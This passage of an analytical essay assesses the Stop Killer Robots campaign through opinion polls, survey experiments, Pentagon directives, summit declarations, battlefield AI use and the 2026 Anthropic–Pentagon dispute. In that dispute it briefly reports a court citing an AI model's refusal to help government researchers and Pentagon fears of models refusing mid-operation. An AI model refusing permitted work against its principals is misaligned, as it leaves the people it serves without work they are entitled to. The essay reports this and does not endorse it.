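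The 2018 results do not show that the countries with the publics most hostile to autonomous weapons are the keenest on a treaty, which is the pattern we would expect if governments followed public opinion on this subject.

| Country | Opposed, 2018 | In favour, 2018 | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 12% | Against a binding instrument in 2026 |
| South Korea | 74% | 15% | Preferred a non-binding agreement in 2026 |
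| Mexico | 64% | 28% | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Belgium | 63% | 17% | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Russia | 59% | 18% | Against a binding instrument in 2026 |
| United States | 52% | 24% | Against a binding instrument in 2026 |
| Brazil | 46% | 36% | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | Voted against the October 2026 resolution |
| India | 37% | 50% | Blocked earlier treaty proposals, according to campaigners |

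Among the 26 countries polled, public opposition to autonomous weapons was highest in Turkey, yet its government rejected binding rules. Brazil proposed negotiations although fewer than half of its respondents opposed the weapons. The poll is eight years older than most of these positions, and nine countries are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign among them that public opposition decided what governments did.

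Campaigners brought the poll figures to diplomats. On 13 November 2019, the day a CCW meeting opened in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reported that almost three in four respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty. Fifteen months later, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported the third wave of the Ipsos survey alongside the news that the talks had stalled because states could not agree on a programme of work.

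### Polls of 2025 and 2026

American opinion looks more divided in recent polls. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults about the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and 48% were against and 39% in favour. But when Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against, as Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Under that supposition, the share who strongly supported development rose by 13 points, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

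This is awkward for the Campaign, because other countries are in fact developing the weapons. It does less damage to the case for a treaty, because a treaty is meant to stop rivals from getting the weapons first. A person could reasonably want the United States to keep up with China and also want both countries to stop.

Several American polls followed in early 2026, during a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, polled 1,976 adults on 25 February and reported that 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). But 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and another 21% favoured deployment.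 So about 70% accepted research on the weapons, whereas the Campaign had originally demanded a ban on development.

Other polls from those weeks are less informative about public opinion of the weapons themselves. In March, 66% of about 2,200 respondents told the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that the military should definitely or probably adopt safeguards. But the question covered both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so respondents who feared only surveillance would also have said yes. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, but some of them may have been judging the company and Hegseth rather than the weapons.

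The widest recent survey found opposition that was milder than the Ipsos polls had suggested. In January 2026 Ipsos interviewed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots*, by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. But only in Britain, at 3.89, did its average fall below 4, the middle of the scale. (The article puts the midpoint at 3.5 in one place, which is a slip.)

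In 2018, 72% of Germans had opposed autonomous weapons. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since "defense system" and "enemy units" sound more acceptable than weapons that choose their own targets. Opinion may also have softened after Russia invaded Ukraine. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. However, a single survey cannot show that the invasion changed anyone's mind.

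People who saw great risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Perhaps these people thought their own army could not do without such a dangerous technology.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published in Security Studies, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite recent surveys of AI researchers as a further sign of aversion to autonomous weapons. Such surveys are better evidence of opinion in the field than the 2015 open letter, since only people who agreed with the letter had reason to sign it.

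### Experiments on how firm the opposition is

Polls are poor at showing why people hold a view. Respondents who think autonomous weapons are accurate may also be more hawkish or fonder of technology, so a link between that belief and support for the weapons could have several causes. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a question. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from what they read.

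Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran a survey experiment on Americans, published in 2016. Without any added context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) summed up the finding as "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". He argued that it was therefore too early to claim that the weapons violated the Martens Clause. Horowitz later said that moral qualms also disappear when people learn that adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons, in a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

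Carpenter objected to the design in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. All of Horowitz's scenarios gave people reasons to like the weapons. None had a robot slaughtering civilians or turning on its owners, and she was sure he would have objected if she had tested only scenarios like those. She also argued that a conscience is supposed to hold people back when breaking a rule would be useful, so a rise in support under favourable assumptions does not show that no moral rule exists. She noted that half of the respondents remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. If that figure is comparable with the 48% opposed at the start, the added support came almost entirely from people who had been unsure.

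Horowitz replied that he had chosen favourable scenarios because Carpenter's survey had already established that the public was opposed, and he wanted to know whether the opposition would hold. He expected unfavourable scenarios to increase opposition. He also doubted that a plain question reveals much when people have barely thought about a subject, since they may produce an opinion on the spot. Despite their disagreement, both found more opponents than supporters and thought that politicians could shift public opinion. But Carpenter has the stronger legal argument, because public conscience would never restrain anyone if it counted only when nothing was at stake.

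Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the complaint that campaigners had frightened the public with science fiction. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and varied whether the question called them "killer robots". Half the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen. They wrote in Good Authority that neither the label nor the viewing questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the viewing questions first.

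With 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. It also didn't assign people to watch science fiction, so heavy viewers may differ from others in ways unrelated to films. Still, the result counts against critics who thought the Campaign's alarming name had produced public opposition. It is also mildly disappointing for the Campaign, which seems to have gained little support from the name.

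#### Accuracy and moral objections

Horowitz had pointed out that someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. *Algorithmic Aversion?* avoids this problem by making people choose between two armed drones. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force's commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village with a drone flown by a remote pilot or with one that picked its own target. The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

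| Information about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, relative to the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.0 times as high | About 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | 10.2 times as high | About 60% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 1.2 times as high (not significant) | About 65% |

The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not. Only the 7% comes directly from the article, and the other shares are rough values calculated by multiplying the odds.

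Few people wanted the autonomous drone at first, partly because they assumed it would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. A majority chose the autonomous drone after reading that it was modestly more accurate. About a third still chose the piloted drone after reading that it was much more dangerous to civilians, which roughly indicates how many people object to autonomous drones on principle.

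This result differs greatly from the Ipsos finding that two-thirds of opponents thought machines should not be allowed to kill. Ipsos offered that statement in a list, and respondents could easily agree with it because they didn't have to give anything up. In the experiment, rejecting the weapons meant more civilian deaths, which most people would not accept. However, respondents had to take the stated accuracy as fact, whereas in a real war the two sides would dispute it.

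The other arguments had less effect. Telling some respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, even though most Americans in another survey thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who cared more about human dignity were more opposed to autonomous weapons. They varied accuracy at random but only measured concern for dignity, a month later, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the finding gives little support to Rosert and Sauer's expectation that dignity would move the public more than law.

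Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, give moral objections more weight. They used two large American surveys to sort people by their reasoning and concluded that moral conviction is common, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially whether civilians are protected. The two studies are compatible, because a third of the public could hold firm moral views without determining the majority's position.

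People outside the United States are also sensitive to accuracy. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and their responses did not differ significantly whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

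The Campaign therefore had broad support that depended partly on the state of the technology. Opposition to autonomous weapons should last if they prove less accurate than soldiers, but if they prove more accurate, governments may find it easy to persuade voters that a ban would cause more deaths.

### Who was paying attention

The Campaign is a useful comparison for early AI advocacy only if it operated in a period of low public attention. Without counts of news stories or internet searches over time, the evidence for this is indirect, and experts have described the period differently. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons were not a "hot button issue" for Americans. But Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, listed them among four uses of AI with "high political salience around the globe", and said this was why so much survey data existed. The Campaign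 itself commissioned some of the best-known surveys, which weakens that reasoning. *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of American opinion in 2018 and 2020, identified self-driving cars as more salient to the public.

Much of the disagreement about attention comes from not specifying whose attention is meant. Journalists were interested from the start, and their coverage of the open letters and *Slaughterbots* made "killer robots" a familiar news topic well before 2023.

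There is much less evidence that voters cared about the issue. In late 2018, 38% of Japanese respondents had no opinion, and two years later neither did 30% of French respondents. Those with an opinion said only which side they took, not whether the issue would change their vote or whether they expected politicians to have a position on it.

Heads of government had even less reason to get involved. For most of these years, ambassadors, disarmament officials and military lawyers handled the talks. The conversation between Trump and Xi that American diplomats mentioned in November 2026 is a late exception. The Campaign therefore had publicity without much political pressure behind it, and the description of the period as one of low salience fits voters and leaders but not the press.

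Military AI remained obscure even after AI in general had become a major public concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that AI could threaten human survival. That month, Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reported a survey in which only 8% of respondents had heard "a lot" about their own military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

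### Before and after 2022

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started the rise in attention to AI, so comparing the years before and after it gives a rough test of whether attention helps the campaign. About 30 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020, and Stop Killer Robots counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument in 2026. The draft text also became far more detailed, but Russia, the United States and Israel remained opposed. On this reading, attention won over undecided governments but not the main opponents.

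The comparison has two weaknesses, apart from other possible causes. The Assembly first voted on the subject in December 2023, so there is no earlier vote to compare with the later ones. The 30 governments and the 130 also supported different things, because a treaty that only regulates some of the weapons requires less of a government than a complete ban.

A good deal else changed at about the same time:

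- Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The war made autonomous weapons seem less hypothetical, which could have alarmed some governments and convinced others that they needed them.
- The coalition had adopted its two-tier approach a year before ChatGPT.
- Guterres and the president of the ICRC set their 2026 deadline in October 2023.
- The Group of Governmental Experts received a more definite task in November 2023, so a longer text was likely in any case.
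- American policy hardened. A Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement about operators' judgement over autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).
- The withdrawals from the landmine treaty were a sign that the climate for disarmament in general was getting worse.

Some of these changes would have helped the Campaign even without a rise in attention, while others would have hurt it, so the true effect of attention could be larger or smaller than the simple comparison implies. The changes are also not all independent of attention. Guterres may have set his deadline partly because AI had become so prominent, in which case the deadline was part of the effect of attention.

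The polls make it unlikely that growing public opposition pushed governments to act. About 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in Carpenter's 2013 survey, 48% in Horowitz's, 52% in a 2018 Ipsos poll and 48% in a 2025 Gallup poll. The questions and samples differed, so small changes mean nothing, but there is no upward trend. Americans became much more worried about AI after 2022 without becoming noticeably more opposed to autonomous weapons.

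## What armies, governments and companies did

Defence ministries, scientists and companies have limited their work on autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. If the Campaign changed anyone's conduct, these limits are the most likely evidence. But some are older than the Campaign, and others weakened once armies wanted the weapons more.

### The American directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although news reports have often described the directive as a ban. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon and then letting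 it choose its own targets. The Campaign uses the word "control", which might rule out a good deal that "judgment" permits.

The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more instructions. Three senior officials must approve each weapon the directive covers before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

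The Pentagon had its own reasons to write such a rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first version addressed "unintended engagements", in which jamming, decoys or other interference leads a weapon to hit something its operators did not mean to attack. The previous summer the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had urged the department to use autonomy more aggressively. A military that plans to rely on autonomy needs rules to prevent accidents, whether or not anyone is campaigning. The coalition was only a month old at the time, so it is not a plausible cause of the rule.

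The Campaign had lobbied for almost ten years when the Department of Defense issued its revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the review. But it imposed no major new limits and included none of the prohibitions the Campaign wanted, and experts thought it would help people building the weapons. Michael Horowitz, who had questioned the Campaign's claims about public opinion, was by then running the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities.

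It is unclear whether the directive ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that no weapon had needed the senior review as of March 2019, and the Pentagon has since declined to discuss the review of particular weapons. The prospect of a review may have discouraged officials from proposing weapons that would need one, but a rule with no known refusals is weak evidence of restraint. The Pentagon must send Congress's defence committees an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029, and a recent law also requires it to notify Congress of every waiver.

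#### Changes in 2026

Official policy in 2026 put much more weight on speed. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for human control, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator could meet that standard with a swarm of drones without choosing any of its targets.

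Some legislators wanted firmer rules. Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a means of stopping them, manual fail-safes and records of how they selected their targets. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by late October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

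In 2021 the Pentagon set out voluntary guidelines for responsible AI, with six tenets that include testing and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published its findings on 14 October 2026. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Hegseth had said in January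 that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The United States rarely creates a new military command, and the last was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November describes its mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

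### Declarations, summits and military doctrine

The US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. It has no legal force. The Campaign may have been an indirect cause, since a government that opposes a treaty has more reason to offer a milder alternative when most other governments want the treaty. But the United States had other motives, as one of the Pentagon's six tenets from 2021 was to work with allies on "global norms". Shared norms would also make it easier for their armed forces to fight together.

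The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. That meeting produced a Call to Action, and a second in Seoul the next year produced a Blueprint for Action. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed each text. Neither text contained binding rules or said that states needed any, and Stop Killer Robots complained about this. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the final document, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China were among those that did not sign.

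The document required very little of its signatories. Governments were to assess the risks of military AI before using it and to record decisions so that someone remained accountable for what automated weapons did. A state could have signed it and still built any weapon. The United States may have refused to sign for reasons that had little to do with weapons. Later that year, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected a "globalist" scheme to control AI, as the Ukrainian news site Glavcom reported in *ШІ отримує більше свободи* ("AI gets more freedom"). His administration might have turned down an international text on any use of AI.

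Even supporters of the summits no longer insist that a person must fire every weapon. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said in A Coruña that the "human in the loop" rule was outdated and no longer held even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that made clear who was responsible at each stage of a weapon's life and throughout the chain of command. Such rules would identify who was to blame for a bad strike without requiring that a person choose the target.

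The Campaign's language appears in some military doctrine. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, compares several standards. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A British military publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while the defence ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Article 36, a British group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and its use in British doctrine is the best textual evidence that the Campaign influenced a military's rules.

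All these standards depend on the word "appropriate", though, and the armed forces usually decide what is appropriate. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack. British doctrine allowed officers to exercise less control than that, so they may have adopted the phrase without the obligation it was meant to impose.

### What happened in war

Reports about "AI weapons" often group autonomous attacks with assisted targeting. In an autonomous attack, the weapon selects the target and strikes it. In assisted targeting, software recommends a target, a person accepts or rejects it, and a pilot or a guided missile carries out the strike. The treaty the Campaign wants would cover only autonomous attacks, but most of the well-documented cases from recent wars are assisted targeting.

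| Conflict | What reports describe | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Drones that could attack without a data link to an operator | Unknown |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Remotely piloted drones, some of which steer themselves at the end of the flight | Usually a pilot; unknown in some cases |
| Gaza, since 2023 | Software that marks people and buildings as possible targets | Officers, some after very brief checks |
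| Iran, 2026 | An AI model that helped to identify targets | People, as far as is publicly known |

#### Libya and Ukraine

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down" soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in Libya the year before. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and said such weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability. The episode is often cited as the first time a weapon selected and killed a person on its own. The report establishes that the Kargu-2 was present and records what the panel believed it could do, but it identifies no particular strike in which a drone selected its own target. The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had carried out the attacks, and the manufacturer later said that the Kargu-2 could not attack without an operator's command.

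By one estimate, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but pilots fly most of them by remote control. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to rely less on remote control. A pilot often loses the radio link just before impact, so engineers have added software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has marked. The pilot still selects the target, so the drone is not yet an autonomous weapon, though further software could let it search for a target by itself.

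News organisations disagree about how far this has gone. According to Glavcom's summary, the Washington Post found that both sides increasingly rely on autonomous systems to strike targets. Banner and Backbone's newsletter, *Banner Brief*, cites a Reuters report of "semi-autonomous" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and an NPR report that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Some of the disagreement is probably about words, since a drone that follows a marked target is semi-autonomous even though a pilot controls it for most of its flight.

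#### Gaza and Iran

Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that Lavender, Israel's best-known targeting software in Gaza, had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The software did not fire weapons itself. The officers said that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that its analysts had to check every target independently. If the officers were right, a human was formally in control but had little time to exercise judgment.

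American forces used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Glavcom's summary of a Washington Post investigation. That is on average about one target every minute and a half. Many analysts can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. At that pace, though, a rule that requires a human to approve each strike may not achieve much unless it also covers how much time and information that person must have.

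Some American experts and legislators want to regulate this kind of software too. CSIS argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a House subcommittee has looked at controls on AI used for "target development" and "engagement recommendation". The Campaign criticises such tools, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of them.

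#### Why the evidence is poor

No public source gives a reliable count of autonomous attacks in these wars. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a processor, but seldom which mode it was in. Video from the drone does not show whether a pilot was sending commands. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy, and armies may want to boast of it to an enemy or deny it in court. To establish whether an attack was autonomous, investigators would need a time-stamped log of who or what selected each target, the kind of record the Senate bill would require.

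Harpy and some missile defences certainly choose their own targets. The public evidence on newer drones does not show that they routinely choose whom to kill, or that a person always makes that choice.

### Researchers and companies before 2026

The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems in February 2018. In April, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would stop working with anyone at the university until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who had helped organise the open letters of 2015 and 2017, led the boycott. KAIST's president promised this almost at once, and the researchers ended the boycott within days.

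The KAIST boycott is the clearest case of an institution meeting a demand from people close to the Campaign. The boycott's leader was a prominent advocate of a ban, and KAIST's promise repeated the movement's phrase. But KAIST's president also said that the university had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott produced a public commitment but did not stop a project. It worked partly because KAIST's reputation depended on foreign colleagues, whereas an arms company would have had much less to lose.

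In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,000 individuals and about 160 companies and other organisations signed at first, including Elon Musk, the AI company DeepMind and its founders. The pledge went further than earlier letters, which had asked governments to act, because it covered the signatories' own work. But no one checks whether they keep their promise, and those who signed were the people least likely to build the weapons anyway. Without a comparison between signatories and similar people who did not sign, the pledge is better evidence of what signatories thought than of how they acted.

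#### Google and Project Maven

Google changed its conduct more visibly, but later reversed the change. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone footage so that analysts had less video to watch. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

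Google's employees deserve most of the credit. The Campaign wrote to Google's leaders and ICRAC gathered academic signatures in support of the employees, but Google could ignore letters from outsiders more easily than the threat of losing engineers. Maven's software also labelled images for people to examine, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Many employees objected to any part in "the business of war", a broader complaint than the Campaign's.

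Other companies took over the work. A commission set up through the REAIM summits now lists Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO uses, among the military AI already in service. Google's refusal changed the supplier and perhaps delayed the software, but the Pentagon still got it.

In February 2025 Google removed the rule against weapons from its principles. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, helped write the announcement, which referred to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The change did not itself break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Five months later Google was one of four companies to receive Pentagon contracts for advanced AI, each worth up to $200 million.

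### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic won another of those contracts, and it says Claude became the department's most widely used advanced model. A dispute between them followed reports that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. The Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

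On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. He issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law six days later, and two courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, and Lin held that it did not support the designation. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

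The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require proof of hostile intent. The evidence included the model's refusal to help some government researchers and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The majority accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's concern that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, required malice.

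The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On the majority's reasoning, a company may say what it likes about autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can exclude the company if it writes those views into a contract.

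Both rulings remain in force. The California injunction blocks the broader restrictions, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November. About eight months after the designation, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

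The June memorandum turned the government's position into a general policy. It directs agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that most observers regard this as a response to Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

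#### How far the refusal reflects the Campaign's norm

Anthropic was prepared to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly much other business, over a limit that no law required. Its refusal is therefore stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on a pledge. However, the company's reasons differed from the Campaign's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. On that view, the objection disappears once the technology improves, whereas the Campaign would prohibit weapons that target people however well they worked.

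The refusal also left a great deal of military work untouched, including work on the 1,000 targets in Iran. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any other advanced model, inside an autonomous weapon. The two sides were arguing mainly about what the Pentagon might do later. The Campaign may have helped make "fully autonomous weapons" a category that a company could name in a contract and the public would recognise, but its influence on Anthropic was probably indirect.

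### Two readings of the record

The events fit two accounts of what the norm of human control has achieved. The hopeful account is that the norm shaped conduct without a treaty, because armies wrote it into doctrine and some scientists and companies refused to work on weapons that lacked human control. The sceptical account is that these limits lasted while they were easy to keep and gave way once the war in Ukraine made cheap autonomous weapons look necessary.

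| Limit | Date | The Campaign's part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2012 | None likely | Longer text in 2023, order to update it in 2026 |
| US political declaration | 2023 | Possible, as pressure for an alternative to a treaty | 58 endorsements by late 2024 |
| REAIM summit texts | 2023 to 2026 | Possible, through its language | Fewer signatures in 2026, none from the US or China |
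| "Meaningful human control" in British doctrine | By 2024 | Likely, for the wording | Still qualified by "context-appropriate" |
| KAIST's promise | 2018 | Strong, through allied researchers | No known breach |
| Future of Life Institute pledge | 2018 | Shared aims and supporters | No system for checking it |
| Google's exit from Maven and rule against weapons | 2018 | Minor; employees mattered more | Google dropped the rule in 2025 |
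| Anthropic's refusal | 2026 | Indirect at most | The Pentagon excluded the company |

The sceptical account explains more of the American record. Google dropped its rule, the Pentagon let its responsible AI office shrink, and the United States went from sponsoring a declaration to refusing a summit text that was weaker than a treaty would be. But Trump returned to office in January 2025, in the middle of these changes, and his administration might have loosened the rules even if Russia had never invaded Ukraine. Still, the Senate committee's proposal for a robotics command had support from both parties, which suggests that demand for the weapons did not depend on one president.

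Anthropic's conduct still supports the hopeful account, since the company kept its limit when demand was high and the penalty was severe. A norm can survive in some companies after governments have stopped respecting it. That may not restrain an army, however, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, as it did after Google left Maven.

Armies may keep people in charge of drones in Ukraine because image recognition still makes mistakes, or because commanders dislike losing control of expensive equipment. If so, human control today is not evidence of either a norm or weak demand. A better test would be an army that has a reliable autonomous weapon, badly needs it and has no legal duty to hold back. If that army still required a person to choose each target and accepted losses as a result, the norm would be having some effect. The sceptics would be right if it removed that person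 as soon as the software was good enough.

Logs from jammed drones in Ukraine could show this, particularly if units with the same software followed different rules. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress could also show it. Continued rejection or modification of weapons by reviewers after 2026 would support the hopeful account, while a run of approvals and urgent waivers would support the sceptical one. Evidence from European armies could help separate the effect of demand from that of American politics. Germany signed the A Coruña text and also fears Russia, so which drones it buys and what it lets them do without a pilot would be more informative than another declaration. Anthropic will face a similar test if Claude becomes reliable enough for the weapons that Amodei said might prove critical.

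## Whether the lesson carries over to advocacy about advanced AI

The Campaign's record applies to AI policy in general only if the two cases are alike in the respects that decided the outcome. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought they were very alike, and in his 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum he called governing autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

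### The dry-run argument

Aguirre listed seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI:

- Rivals have a natural reason to race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armies will certainly be involved with autonomous weapons and may be involved with AGI.
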